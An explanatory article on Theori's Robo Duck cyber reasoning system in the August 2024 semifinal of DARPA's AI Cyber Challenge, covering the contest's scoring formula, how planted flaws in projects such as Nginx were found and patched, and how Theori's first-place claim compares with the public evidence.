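# Theori in the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, August 2024

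## What the semifinal counted as finding and fixing a bug

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition to build programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched it in August 2023 and ended it two years later. ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, joined as a partner, which the AIxCC news page lists under 21 March 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided technology and expertise under the plan DARPA (2023) announced at the launch. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Nearly 40 systems entered, and DARPA (2024) gave each of the top seven $2 million and a place in the 2025 final. One of the seven was Robo Duck, built by the security firm Theori.

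Programs of this kind are called cyber reasoning systems. DARPA had already run a contest for them, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Its targets were hundreds of compiled programs that the organisers wrote for it. Compiled code is hard to read, but as Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) explains, each program was self-contained and ready to run. An AIxCC target was an open-source repository of up to a gigabyte of source code, and an input might pass through a network stack or a file system before it reached the faulty code. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2016 systems also attacked one another. AIxCC systems only had to find and fix bugs.

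Team Atlanta, a rival finalist whose members include veterans of the earlier contest in 2016, recalls that systems that protected their availability score in that contest tended to beat systems that fixed bugs. DARPA wanted to avoid a repeat. Its *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) lists among its aims that teams should work on finding and repairing flaws, not on defeating the scoring algorithm.

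### The five projects

Every system received the same five challenge projects, each a modified copy of a real open-source project.

| Project | What it does | Language of its planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Core of the Linux operating system | C |
| Jenkins | Server that builds and tests software automatically | Java |
| Nginx | Web server | C |
| SQLite3 | Small database engine that runs inside other programs | C |
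| Apache Tika | Parser that reads many file formats | Java |

DARPA named the kernel and Jenkins months before the semifinal and released practice versions of both. Team Atlanta also counts Nginx among the projects known in advance, which leaves only Tika and SQLite3 unknown to the teams until the semifinal.

The organisers planted vulnerabilities in these copies. *Two-year Recap* (2025), by lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, gives the total as 59. That is consistent with the percentages in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), since the 22 flaws that the systems found between them are 37% of 59. DARPA had promised that fewer than a third would derive from existing vulnerabilities, so a system could not find most of them by recognising famous bugs.

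Some of the flaws were in features that the organisers had invented. The security blogger roundofthree analyses one in the challenge version of Nginx, which had an added list of blocked addresses. When a request removes the first address, the program frees that entry's memory but keeps pointing to it, so the next lookup reads freed memory, a bug known as a use after free. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes a backdoor in Jenkins that ran an attacker's command on the host machine when certain conditions held.

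### From an input to an accepted find

The practice version of the kernel shows what a system had to do. AIxCC reintroduced a real flaw from 2021 in the code for TIPC, a protocol that machines in a cluster use to exchange messages. One function receives an encryption key from another machine. It reserves memory based on the size of the message, then copies in as many bytes as a length field inside the message specifies, without checking that the two numbers agree. A short message with a large value in that field therefore causes the function to write past the end of the reserved memory.

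Each system started with a repository whose history the organisers had rewritten. They had collapsed the project's past into one large initial commit (a commit is one recorded change to the source code) and added their own commits after it. These histories had fewer than 100 commits, according to *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) by Trail of Bits, another finalist. Only the commits after the first were in scope. Many of these were harmless, and none contained more than one planted vulnerability.

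To get credit for finding the missing check, a system had to supply a proof of vulnerability, which was an input that detectably triggered the flaw when sent through a harness. A harness is a small program that feeds supplied data into one part of the project. The kernel harness read a file of raw bytes. The first four bytes gave the number of commands, and each command sent either a network packet or a configuration message to the kernel. So the system had to work out which bytes would switch TIPC on and then deliver a malformed key.

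Team Atlanta found producing a crashing input much harder than recognising bad code. The team had spent the winter on static analysis, which looks for flaws in source code without running it. Part of that work used language model agents, which work in steps and call tools. Once the organisers made clear that a find needed a crashing input, the team turned towards fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. A fuzzer that finds a bug therefore almost always has the input that triggers it.

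The input worked if it made a sanitizer report a forbidden operation, such as a write past the end of a buffer. A sanitizer is a checker that monitors a program as it runs. For C code this test is fairly clear-cut, since no correct program writes past the end of a buffer. Attacks are harder to define for Java programs such as Jenkins, which exists partly to run commands, so somebody has to decide which commands count as an attack. The organisers chose the checks in Jazzer, a fuzzing tool for Java.

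Along with the input, the system had to name the sanitizer it expected to fire and the commit that introduced the flaw. By Team Atlanta's account, an earlier plan asked instead for the weakness class, the type of flaw in the public CWE list. Weakness classes can overlap. The TIPC bug, for example, fits "heap-based buffer overflow", "out-of-bounds write" and "improper input validation" about equally well. A commit is unambiguous, and a system can find it mechanically by running its input against older versions of the project to find the first one that fails. If the system halves the range each time, searching 100 commits takes about seven builds, though seven builds of the kernel take up much of an afternoon's contest.

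The system then sent everything to the scoring server, which returned a tracking number for the submission. If the right sanitizer fired on the latest version of the code, the server issued a separate identifier for the vulnerability. The organisers' instructions, which Theori republished with its 2024 source code, allowed one working find per commit. The server rejected any further ones as duplicates.

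### From an accepted find to a patch

A patch was a file listing changes to the source code, and it had to carry the identifier of the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The server gave out that identifier only after accepting the system's own proof of vulnerability, so a system scored nothing for a perfect repair of a flaw it could not trigger. Zhang and colleagues list this among the semifinal's faults because it held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers dropped the rule for the final. The rule did have one practical benefit, which was that any system able to submit a patch already had a crashing input to test it on.

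The server applied the patch to the latest version of the project, without any other patches. The patch scored one point if it then passed both the functional and the security tests, and zero otherwise. The functional tests checked that the software still worked; a system could run the public ones itself, but the organisers kept others hidden. The security tests checked that the sanitizer reported no errors.

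The AIxCC practice project shows why both were necessary. Deleting three lines from the faulty file stops the sanitizer from reporting an error, but the functional tests then fail. The kernel developers' own fix added checks that the message is long enough to hold a key and that the announced length matches the real one. DARPA also banned cruder tricks, such as eliminating a memory error by removing every call that frees memory, or making the program evade the sanitizer.

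The server reported only whether a patch applied and the project still compiled, not whether the repair had worked. One of Team Atlanta's patches stopped the crash and passed every public test but failed the hidden functional tests.

The sources disagree on whether a real, unplanted bug could score. DARPA promised the same points for such bugs as for planted ones, with their patches judged after the event. Team Atlanta, which found a real bug in SQLite3, writes that previously unknown bugs did not count. Both accounts can be right, because the guide credited real bugs only in the commits added on top of the original code, and the SQLite3 bug was probably in the original code.

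### Time, machines and money

Each project had its own four-hour round, and a system carried nothing over between rounds. It ran on three machines, each with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 GB of memory. Its only internet connection was a relay to the language model companies, where it had $100 of credit to spend on each project.

The relay gave access to a fixed list of commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. DARPA barred teams from bringing models they had trained or tuned themselves because it wanted to learn what general-purpose models could add.

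A hundred dollars was not enough for even the cheapest model on the list to read the whole Linux kernel once. Theori calculated that a single read by that model, Claude 3 Haiku, would cost about $130 at $0.25 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), which implies some 520 million tokens. Time was a tighter limit than money. According to the instructions that Theori republished, the relay limited Haiku to 100,000 tokens a minute, or 24 million in four hours, so a system that did nothing else could have put about a twentieth of the kernel through the model before the round ended.

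### The score

DARPA's guide of April 2024 multiplies three quantities:

team score = D × A × f

**D is the diversity multiplier.** It depends on how many weakness classes a system found and how many it patched, out of all the classes present:

D = 1 + log₁₀(1 + found) / (2 log₁₀(1 + all)) + log₁₀(1 + patched) / (2 log₁₀(1 + all))

If a contest has seven classes and a system finds flaws in four of them and patches flaws in three, the second term of D is 0.699 / 1.806 = 0.387 and the third is 0.602 / 1.806 = 0.333. D is then 1 + 0.387 + 0.333 = 1.72, which raises the system's whole score by 72%. D can be at most 2.

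One flaw is enough to get credit for a class, so a second use after free adds nothing to D. Because of the logarithm, the first classes found add the most. With seven possible classes, the first adds 0.167 and the last only 0.032. DARPA (2023) expected this multiplier to reward work across languages too, since some languages are more prone to certain classes. The AIxCC results board supports this, with four groups of classes for C (out-of-bounds access, integer overflow, use after free, null pointer dereference) and four different ones for Java (path traversal, command injection, unsafe deserialization, server-side request forgery), so a system that worked only on C could find at most half the groups.

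**A is the accuracy multiplier.** It starts at 1 and falls as inaccurate submissions pile up:

A = c × σ((d − n) / m)

Here n is the number of inaccurate submissions, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constant d sets where the drop is centred, m sets how steep it is, and c scales the curve so that A is 1 when n is 0. If d were 10 and m were 2, which are invented values, a system would lose 7% of its score with five inaccurate submissions and half with ten.

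Duplicate submissions counted as inaccurate. This mattered a lot for fuzzing, which tends to find the same flaw repeatedly through different inputs. A system that submitted them all gained one point for the flaw and lost part of its total score across all five projects. A second patch for the same vulnerability also counted as inaccurate, even if it was better than the first. Since the server never revealed whether the first patch had worked, submitting another guaranteed a penalty for only a possible gain. Badly formatted submissions carried no penalty.

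**The last factor, f, adds up finds and patches:**

f = a log₁₀(1 + finds/a) + b × patches

Each patch adds b, however many came before it. Finds go through a logarithm, so each adds less than the one before, and none can add more than 0.434, whatever the value of a. DARPA wrote that it meant to weight repair more heavily than discovery, to make the systems more acceptable to the people who might use them afterwards. It also broke ties first by the number of patches that scored. But a patch required an accepted find, so discovery was worth more to a system than the points from its own term in the formula.

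DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required finalists to rank high, score above zero, and outscore a baseline of publicly available tools.

The guide gives no values for a, b, c, d or m, so readers cannot compute a team's score from it alone, even with a complete list of the team's finds, patches and rejected submissions.

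## How Theori built Robo Duck for the semifinal

Theori is a security research firm in Austin, Texas, whose work includes auditing code for flaws. Many of its staff play capture the flag, a contest in which teams score by breaking into deliberately weak programs. At DEF CON, the convention that hosted the semifinal, Theori's players and their partners won the capture-the-flag contest for the third year in a row. Robo Duck is named after the company's team, The Duck. The firm also had a group that worked on using and securing AI, and some of its people had built a cyber reasoning system before. Theori (2025) mentions members from Mayhem, the team that won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Tyler Nighswander, who spoke for the company on the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), was on that team.

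The contest also suited the company's business. Auditors waste expensive hours on false alarms, and a tool that must supply a crashing input with every bug it reports raises very few of them.

### A late entry with two people

One of the two ways into the contest was a funded track, in which DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each in March 2024 to develop their systems (Trail of Bits, 2024). Theori did not apply, because it thought too little information was available to write a proposal it believed in. The dates on the scoring guide support this. DARPA released a draft for comment on 13 December 2023 and the final version on 29 March 2024, so the funded teams must have had at most a draft when they wrote their proposals.

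Another version of the guide came out on 19 April. Theori submitted a plan for the open track, which did not include the $1 million, shortly before the track closed at the end of that month. The organisers accepted it in May. Theori was busy and unsure how the contest would go, so it assigned only two employees, both highly experienced.

Theori's two developers wrote the code between May and July, "hastily" by Theori's description. The organisers opened each team's private code repository on 30 May and started running the systems on contest infrastructure on 21 June. Trail of Bits submitted its system in mid-July. If Theori submitted at about the same time, its developers had less than four weeks to watch Robo Duck run on that infrastructure.

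### Language models as helpers to older methods

In its September 2024 post, Theori said the design merged traditional static and dynamic techniques with the strongest commercial language models. Dynamic techniques, such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, examine a program while it runs. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that would take the program down a chosen path. Theori called both methods exciting and versatile, but with three machines and four hours per project, it did not want to depend on them alone. It aimed to improve the existing methods with language models.

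Google (2024) took a similar view in its suggestions for the contest. It pointed out that static analysis tends to raise many false alarms and has trouble showing that an attacker can reach the flaw it reports, and it expected language models to make such analysis more accurate.

Theori later gave a different account of its thinking. In a post about the 2025 version, Theori writes that the team was "LLM-first" from the outset, with language models doing every part of the job and fuzzing and static analysis as backup. In the 2024 post, those older methods are the base and the models improve them. The 2024 post is better evidence for the semifinal because Theori wrote it six weeks after the event, when only the semifinal version had competed. The later post describes a program that Theori wrote between August 2024 and June 2025, and some of its components may not have existed in the semifinal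 version.

### Why not give the model all the code?

Theori rejected the simplest design, giving a language model the whole project and asking it to find the bugs. It also rejected a cheaper variant, giving the model each commit and asking what the commit broke.

It objects to the second on the grounds that whether a change is safe often depends on code somewhere else. For example, shortening a buffer does no harm if everything that writes to it writes less than the new length, and neither does removing a length check if the caller has already made the same check. In the challenge version of Nginx, the evidence for the use after free is spread across several functions. According to Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025), one web request header adds an address to the blocked list, another removes it, and the next request on the same connection makes a third function read the list.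 Somebody looking only at the removal code would see neither the function that follows the leftover pointer nor the code that lets an outsider trigger both steps.

Giving the model everything would supply that context, but in 2024 Theori saw several obstacles. The largest context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 2 million tokens. Only Gemini offered one that large, and that version was not available in the contest. Even that window would have held less than half a percent of the Linux kernel. Models then also tended to perform worse as their windows filled up, and long inputs were slow and expensive.

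Claude 3 Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens, so the contest's $100 of credit would have bought 400 million tokens, enough to read about three-quarters of the kernel. That would have left no money for the model's output, which cost extra, or for writing patches.

In practice the speed limit would have stopped Haiku after only $6 worth of text. The limits in the instructions that Theori republished applied to each model separately, so a system could have run several side by side. But the listed limits for all the OpenAI and Anthropic chat models, including second copies hosted on Microsoft's cloud, add up to 1.14 million tokens a minute. Over four hours that is about 274 million tokens, or roughly half the kernel. (The organisers had not yet set limits for Google's models.)

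These sums rule out reading the whole kernel, but no system needed to, because only the commits the organisers added were in scope. A more realistic option was to show a model one commit and let it look up surrounding code as needed. Theori knew in 2024 that models could call tools, and mentions it in the post, but does not say whether Robo Duck's models looked up code this way at the time, as those in the 2025 version did.

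### What the models could do, and what they are known to have done

Theori lists several ways a language model can help find vulnerabilities. The model can write test inputs that give a fuzzer a better starting point than random bytes, and new harnesses that target a narrower part of the project. In this contest, these harnesses could only help with the search, because the final input still had to work through one of the organisers' harnesses.

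A model can also edit the source code to remove obstacles to fuzzing. Many file formats contain a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, and a program may reject any file whose checksum is wrong. The fuzzer's random changes almost never produce a correct checksum, so almost all of its files are rejected. Removing the check lets the fuzzer explore the code behind it, but any crashing input then needs a valid checksum before it works on the real program. The last job on the list is sorting the bugs that are found, which was useful in the semifinal because duplicate submissions lowered a team's score.

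Theori says that models can do all of these things, but not that the 2024 version did any of them. It immediately adds that it looks forward to what it can put together for the 2025 final.

A week later, Theori's *Offensive Security with Large Language Models (2)* (2024) gave a more detailed example of models helping static analysis. It summarises an outside study built around CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through source code. CodeQL needs a list of sources, where an attacker's data comes in, and sinks, where that data becomes dangerous. For code from outside libraries, a person normally has to identify these by hand, and again when the library changes.

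The post illustrates this with a real flaw from 2021, CVE-2021-41269. When an attacker supplies an invalid expression, the function that parses it raises an error. The error-handling code then passes the attacker's text to a library function that builds an error message and can run parts of the text as instructions. If that library function isn't labelled as a sink, an analyser will treat the call as an ordinary error message. In the study's method, a language model labels the sources and sinks, a program converts the labels into a form that CodeQL accepts, and the model then checks CodeQL's results to remove false alarms. The post shows what Theori's researchers were reading in September 2024, but it does not describe Robo Duck.

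Theori says fairly little about the 2024 version of Robo Duck, a Python program with a simple, modular structure. The system combined static and dynamic analysis with language models, and it used the models to write patches. In its posts, Theori does not name the static analyser or say how much fuzzing the system did or which model did which job. The most important omission is how Robo Duck produced crashing inputs, which Team Atlanta thought was much harder than spotting bad code.

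The semifinal code and a technical report that Theori sent to DARPA after the semifinal would settle these questions. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the semifinal code separately from the code for the final. The comparison of the finalists by Zhang and colleagues does not help because it covers the 2025 systems.

### Patching

Theori has said more about repair. The basic idea is to show a language model the faulty code and ask for new code that does the same thing without the flaw. Making this work reliably was substantially harder than the company expected.

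One difficulty is deciding what "the same thing" means. For example, another flaw in the challenge version of Nginx is in the code that reads a blocked address. It copies the address into a buffer with room for 16 characters without checking its length, so a longer address overflows the buffer. A patch could reject the whole request, skip the bad address, or cut it off after 16 characters. All three stop the overflow, but they leave Nginx behaving differently, and it is unclear from the flawed code which behaviour its author wanted. A human programmer would face the same choice but could usually ask somebody.

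Theori settled for an automated check, which required the patched project to compile and pass the public tests. The company acknowledged that the check was incomplete because the organisers also had hidden tests.

Theori relied on language models to repair flaws, although some could be repaired without one. A system already had to identify the commit that introduced a flaw, so it could undo that commit. Google called this the obvious approach but warned that the commit might also contain legitimate changes that the functional tests relied on. It proposed delta debugging, which tries out parts of a change to isolate the part responsible for the flaw.

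If the model fixes a flaw by rewriting the entire file, a long file may not fit in its context window. The model also has to reproduce perhaps thousands of lines exactly while changing only a few. Theori found that the models of 2024 often made accidental edits when doing this, which can break functions unrelated to the flaw.

The alternative is a diff, which lists only the changed lines and a few unchanged ones around them to show where the change goes. Accidents are less likely with a diff, but the unchanged lines have to match the file. If a model miscounts the line numbers or misquotes a neighbouring line, a strict patching tool may reject the diff or apply it in the wrong place.

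To remedy this, the 2025 version uses a sequence alignment function to compare the model's diff with the file, work out where the change belongs and try to correct small ambiguities (Theori, 2025). Theori says that it largely wrote this patch generator in mid-2024, so the semifinal version probably already placed diffs this way.

Robo Duck could test whether a patch had removed a flaw by rerunning the crashing input that had earned it credit for finding the flaw. Theori also used these inputs to guide the patching. The test can miss a bad patch, because a patch can block that one input and leave another route to the same flaw open. This was a serious weakness in the semifinal, where systems got no feedback on their patches and were penalized for second attempts, so Robo Duck had to rely on its own tests to check its first patch.

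### Keeping the system running

Theori thought robustness was perhaps the most important quality, since a system that crashes early gets no benefit from being good at finding bugs. Robo Duck had to process projects that its developers had never seen and interpret replies from language models, which the company describes as "notorious for making up nonsense". Using Python added to the risk. Python is quick to write, but it does not check in advance that values are of the type the code expects, so a mistake in a rarely used line can stay hidden until the program reaches that line during a round.

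Theori wrote Robo Duck to return the most useful result it could and carry on when something looked wrong, because nobody could step in to fix problems during the semifinal. During development, programmers often want a program to stop immediately with an error message instead, so that somebody can read it and fix the cause.

Suppose the program prompts a model for five suspicious functions, and one of the five names it gets back does not exist in the project. If the program requires every name to be valid, it stops and loses the four good leads. The organisers' platform could restart a crashed program, but this does not help if the same reply or the same odd file crashes it again. A more tolerant program drops the invalid name and investigates the other four.

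Tolerance lets mistakes get further before anything catches them. This did little harm in bug finding, where a false lead wasted some time and credit but went no further because it never produced a crashing input. Patches were riskier because a bad one could pass every test Robo Duck could run and still fail the organisers' hidden tests.

The two developers also used their professional skills to audit Robo Duck's code for unsafe assumptions, especially any that could halt the whole system. They could not learn how often these precautions had mattered, because Theori received the vulnerabilities and patches that Robo Duck had submitted but not its logs.

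## What Robo Duck found, and what "first place" means

On 11 August 2024, DARPA named the seven finalists: Theori, Trail of Bits, Team Atlanta, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain. To receive $2 million and compete in the final, each team had to agree to publish its system after the final under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Theori could therefore keep Robo Duck's code private for another year. All seven teams have since published their systems, as AIxCC's archive shows.

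### What the systems found between them

The figures in DARPA's announcement are totals for all the systems. The systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C projects and 4 in Java projects. They found at least one vulnerability in every project and produced at least one patch for four of the five. Each vulnerability counts once, no matter how many systems found it.

Andrew Carney managed the contest for DARPA. His slides for the 2025 ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, confirm the total of 59 planted vulnerabilities and report that the systems together patched 25% of them. He gives the average time to a patch as two hours, half of a project's round.

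The systems also found one bug that nobody had planted. It was in SQLite3's text search, in code that reads a list of settings as pairs of names and values. If a user supplies a name without a value, the code reads one place past the end of the list, gets an empty pointer and crashes. DARPA's announcement does not name the finder. lkmidas, a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, credits Team Atlanta. So does David Wheeler of the Open Source Security Foundation, who supported the contest and also reports that SQLite's developers had fixed the bug (Wheeler 2024, *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*). Team Atlanta writes that it was the only team to find a real bug. If so, the organisers had planted every bug that Robo Duck found.

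Sources disagree on the size of the field. DARPA received "nearly 40" systems and Trail of Bits counts 39 teams, while Georgia Tech (2024) and Zhang and colleagues both count 42. Georgia Tech's figure is for teams that qualified for the semifinal, so perhaps a few of them never delivered a system that ran. In a press release, Theori (2025) calls the result a "dominant first-place victory" and puts the field at more than 100 teams. It doesn't explain that figure, which may include teams that signed up but did not qualify.

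### First by which measure?

DARPA scored every system with its published formula and verified the results, so the organisers must have had a full ranking, but they do not appear to have published it. DARPA's announcement, AIxCC's results board and the semifinal chart in Carney's slides all list the finalists alphabetically. For the 2025 final, Carney gives every team's score to two decimal places. The AIxCC archive also offers the software that computed the final's scores, but lists no such software for the semifinal.

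People involved in the contest also used the word "win" loosely. lkmidas writes that his team won the semifinal, and Wheeler counts seven winners. Theori won in that sense too, but it claims first place among all the submissions, on the grounds that Robo Duck earned the most "achievements" and found the most classes of bugs.

An achievement was a badge on the leaderboard that visitors saw at DEF CON. Trail of Bits says the board showed which team was first to discover each vulnerability and which was first to patch it. Teams found 22 vulnerabilities and patched 15, which makes 37 badges. Trail of Bits reports being first to discover three bugs and first to patch six, for nine badges. Team Atlanta had six, five of them for discoveries. If Theori had more than any other team, it had at least ten. Theori's post includes a chart of achievements over time, but the text gives no total.

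Badges did not count toward the score, however. The scoring formula had no term for speed, so a system that found a bug ten minutes after a rival got no badge but the same credit. The board could therefore leave out finds that earned points. Trail of Bits, for example, had six first patches but only three badges for finds. Since every patch needed an accepted find, at least three of its finds must have earned points without a badge.

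A find also counted the same as a patch on the board, but Trail of Bits estimates that a patch was worth roughly three times as many points. On that estimate, Trail of Bits' nine badges were worth about as many points as 21 finds, or about twice what a team would have earned from ten badges that were all for finds. This comparison is very rough, because it leaves out the accuracy and variety multipliers and every success that came second, but it shows that the team with the most badges could have been well behind on score.

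A system needed an accepted find or patch to earn a badge, so the system with the most badges had also done much of what the formula rewarded. Robo Duck's official score was therefore probably high, though not necessarily the highest.

Theori's other ground, the number of weakness classes, did enter the official formula. The closest thing to an official check on it is AIxCC's board, which shows whether each finalist found or patched bugs in each of eight groups of classes. The board shows this graphically, without totals, and Theori's post doesn't state its own total in words either. lkmidas gives one for 42-b3yond-6ug, which found bugs in four of the eight groups and patched them in two. For Robo Duck to have found bugs in the most groups, it must have found them in at least five.

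A lead of that size added few points. If the formula counted eight classes, finding a fifth class added about 0.04 to a multiplier that ran from 1 to 2, which raised a system's score by roughly 3%. One extra patch could easily have added more.

Theori's two grounds support a claim that it led on achievements and variety, but only the official scores could show that it came first outright. Theori may have seen those scores by the time it wrote its post, six weeks after the event, because the organisers had already sent it the vulnerabilities and patches that Robo Duck had submitted. The post quotes no scores, though, and Trail of Bits wrote after the semifinal that it did not know the final scores.

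### Project by project

According to AIxCC's board, a team had to find more than one vulnerability, in more than one class, to be among the top seven, so Robo Duck found at least two. Theori's post has a chart of Robo Duck's proofs and patches for each project that would give the full count, but the text around it doesn't include the numbers.

The public evidence of what Robo Duck found is firmest for Nginx. Theori has published some of the proofs and patches that Robo Duck produced during the semifinal. The first ones it released were all for Nginx, because that was the only challenge project the organisers had made public by September 2024. Robo Duck evidently found flaws in Nginx and wrote patches for them, but Theori's post doesn't say how many of those patches passed the organisers' hidden tests.

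The field as a whole also did best on Nginx. Wheeler, describing the organisers' dashboard a week after the event, wrote that the systems had found and fixed many of the planted flaws in Nginx and a few in most of the other projects, but had struggled with the Linux kernel. The organisers' labels for the planted flaws in Nginx run to at least 17. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024) later used the competition's Nginx project to test language models, partly because its release was so recent that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

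A member of the rival team 42-b3yond-6ug, lkmidas, writes that his team was the only one to find a bug in the kernel, which would mean that Robo Duck found none there. He was writing a year later and says he no longer had his team's exact counts. But he had worked on the kernel himself, analysing the harnesses to work out what a well-formed input looked like, and a find that no other team made is easy to remember. His statement is also consistent with DARPA's statement that the systems found something in every project.

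Shortly after the event, Team Atlanta had the impression that no system had worked properly on the kernel. If DARPA is right, at least one did. Theori's chart could show whether lkmidas is right about Robo Duck. Theori's text mentions no kernel find, but this only weakly supports lkmidas, because the text mentions no finds in Jenkins, Tika or SQLite3 either.

A zero on the kernel would be weak evidence of how good Robo Duck was. Team Atlanta had put most of its engineering effort into the kernel, and its system could find and repair the practice flaw in TIPC, but if lkmidas is right, Team Atlanta got nothing from the kernel in the semifinal. The team points out that the kernel has about 20 million lines of code and Tika about 200,000, yet each got four hours. The kernel was probably the only project nobody patched, in which case all 11 C patches were for Nginx and SQLite3.

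On SQLite3, Team Atlanta says that its own system did relatively well. Theori gives no written figure for Robo Duck.

DARPA's totals establish that at least one system found a planted flaw in Jenkins, but neither DARPA nor Theori says in writing whether Robo Duck did. The same is true of Tika. The totals also don't show which teams patched the four Java flaws, because they count flaws, not each team's successes. Robo Duck could have patched all four or none.

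Other teams recall that Java was hard. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) lists better testing and handling of Java projects among its lessons from the semifinal. Team Atlanta's Java system struggled with Tika, and the team suspects this was partly because Tika opens files embedded in other files. DARPA also found that the semifinal systems did best on C.

Part of the difficulty is that the Java checks can require an exact piece of text. If a program lets an outsider choose which code it loads, Jazzer, the tool that supplied the semifinal's Java checks, detects the flaw only when an input makes the program load a class named "jaz.Zer". Team Atlanta notes that the input fails if even one letter is wrong or the "Z" is lowercase. In C, a fuzzer can usually overrun a buffer with any bytes, provided there are enough of them.

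An empty result can also come from a technical failure. 42-b3yond-6ug scored nothing on one or two projects, and its members found from the logs that their system had hit errors while building the software and had stopped working on those targets. Theori did not have Robo Duck's full logs in September 2024, so if Robo Duck had found nothing in a project, its developers could not easily have told whether it had searched unsuccessfully or never started searching.

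### One planted Nginx flaw, from commit to patch

roundofthree has published an analysis of three of the planted Nginx flaws. One of them, which the organisers labelled CPV11, is simple enough to follow from beginning to end. Theori's post doesn't say whether Robo Duck found it.

The flaw is in an invented feature that reports what kind of machine the server runs on. At start-up, Nginx allocates a small record and fills in details of the processor, memory and operating system. If a setting called remote_admin is off, Nginx then frees the record, presumably because outsiders are not supposed to see it, but keeps the pointer to it.

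Another function produces the /host_specs page, which displays these details. It follows the pointer and prints the three entries without checking remote_admin, so anyone who requests the page makes Nginx read memory it has already freed. This is a use after free, like the flaw in the list of blocked addresses.

The result depends on how the machine manages freed memory. roundofthree found that with the standard Linux memory allocator, the process handling the request crashes. With jemalloc, an alternative allocator, the old record stays intact and the visitor receives the details, with no outward sign of a problem. roundofthree could also use the flaw under jemalloc to learn a memory address, then combine that with another planted flaw to run code on the server. A sanitizer tracks which memory the program has freed, so it reports the forbidden read even when the program doesn't crash.

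The proof of vulnerability is an ordinary web request for one page. A fuzzer making random changes might take a long time to produce the eleven characters of "/host_specs", but a person or language model that had read the code could write the request immediately. Versions of Nginx from before the feature was added don't have this page and handle the request without trouble, so searching through older versions leads to the commit that introduced the flaw.

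The shortest patch deletes the line that frees the record. The server then runs normally and the sanitizer reports no error. But every visitor can access the details even when remote_admin is off, which the setting was apparently meant to prevent.

Another short patch clears the pointer after freeing the record, but the page function would then follow the empty pointer and crash. A sound patch would also make the page function check the pointer and return an error if there is no record. The code that cleans up when Nginx shuts down uses the same pointer, so it needs checking too.

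Deleting the line would have passed two of Robo Duck's own checks, because Nginx would still compile and the original input would no longer trigger the sanitizer. Only a public test that requested the page with remote_admin off and expected a refusal could have exposed the problem before Robo Duck used its one penalty-free attempt.

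## How the lessons held up in the 2025 final

Zhang and colleagues name two faults in the semifinal that the organisers corrected for the final: the rule that tied every patch to the system's own proof of vulnerability, and the amount of engineering needed to fit each repository to the contest. For the final, the organisers used projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, which already supplies build instructions and, usually, harnesses.

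### New rules and a larger budget

In 2025 a system could submit a patch for a flaw it had not triggered. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one input was more likely to fail. Robo Duck and the systems from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and Lacrosse used the new option to patch without a proof. Robo Duck held such patches back for at least 45 minutes, and whether it then submitted them depended on how well its patches for proven flaws had done.

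Those three systems also had the lowest shares of correct patches, at 32%, 23% and 33%, while the other four reached 75% or more. Patching without proof seems to have made them less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Lacrosse submitted only three patches, and Zhang and colleagues found that the bad patches from the other two came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems wrote patches in parallel and didn't remove duplicates well enough. The new rule also had clear benefits. Carney reports that the systems patched 11 real Java flaws in the final, three of them without a proof.

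The organisers also dropped the Linux kernel, which nearly every system had failed on in 2024. That left only C and Java projects that worked with OSS-Fuzz.

Each team now had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in model credit. The credit averaged about $940 for each of the final's 53 challenges, compared with $100 per project in the semifinal. The final ran for about 143 hours, with several challenges open at once. Teams could use models they had trained themselves, and they had three unscored rehearsal rounds, which the semifinal lacked.

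Speed now affected the score as well. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, and both values fell over time to half at the deadline. A second proof of the same flaw no longer lowered a system's accuracy, but a duplicate patch still did. Systems could also earn points by judging whether a static analysis report was right, and by submitting a "bundle" that correctly linked proofs, patches or reports about the same flaw.

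### What the 2025 Robo Duck did about the problems of 2024

The larger budget let Theori use models to screen a project's code in bulk, which it could not afford in 2024. The 2025 version gives models either one function at a time or several files of probably related code, and asks them to list suspected bugs in a single reply. It also runs Infer, a conventional static analyser. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms in Theori's set-up, and the models also raised many false alarms.

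Robo Duck sorts these reports by first asking a model whether each one is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to those two words to give the report a score between 0 and 1. By Theori's figures, this costs about $0.001 a report, compared with about $0.50 for a full review by a language model agent. For 10,000 reports, scoring would cost $10 and reviewing them all would cost $5,000. Robo Duck reviews at most the top fifth, which would cost $1,000, and stops earlier if it reaches a spending cap. The semifinal's $100 budget would have paid for 200 reviews and nothing else.

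The reviewing agent can look up definitions and references elsewhere in the project, which gives it the context a commit lacks. When a challenge consists of a set of changes, another agent searches outwards from those changes. In an example that Theori chose to publish, this agent found all three flaws in a set of changes to Nginx, including the use-after-free in the list of blocked addresses, and raised no false alarms.

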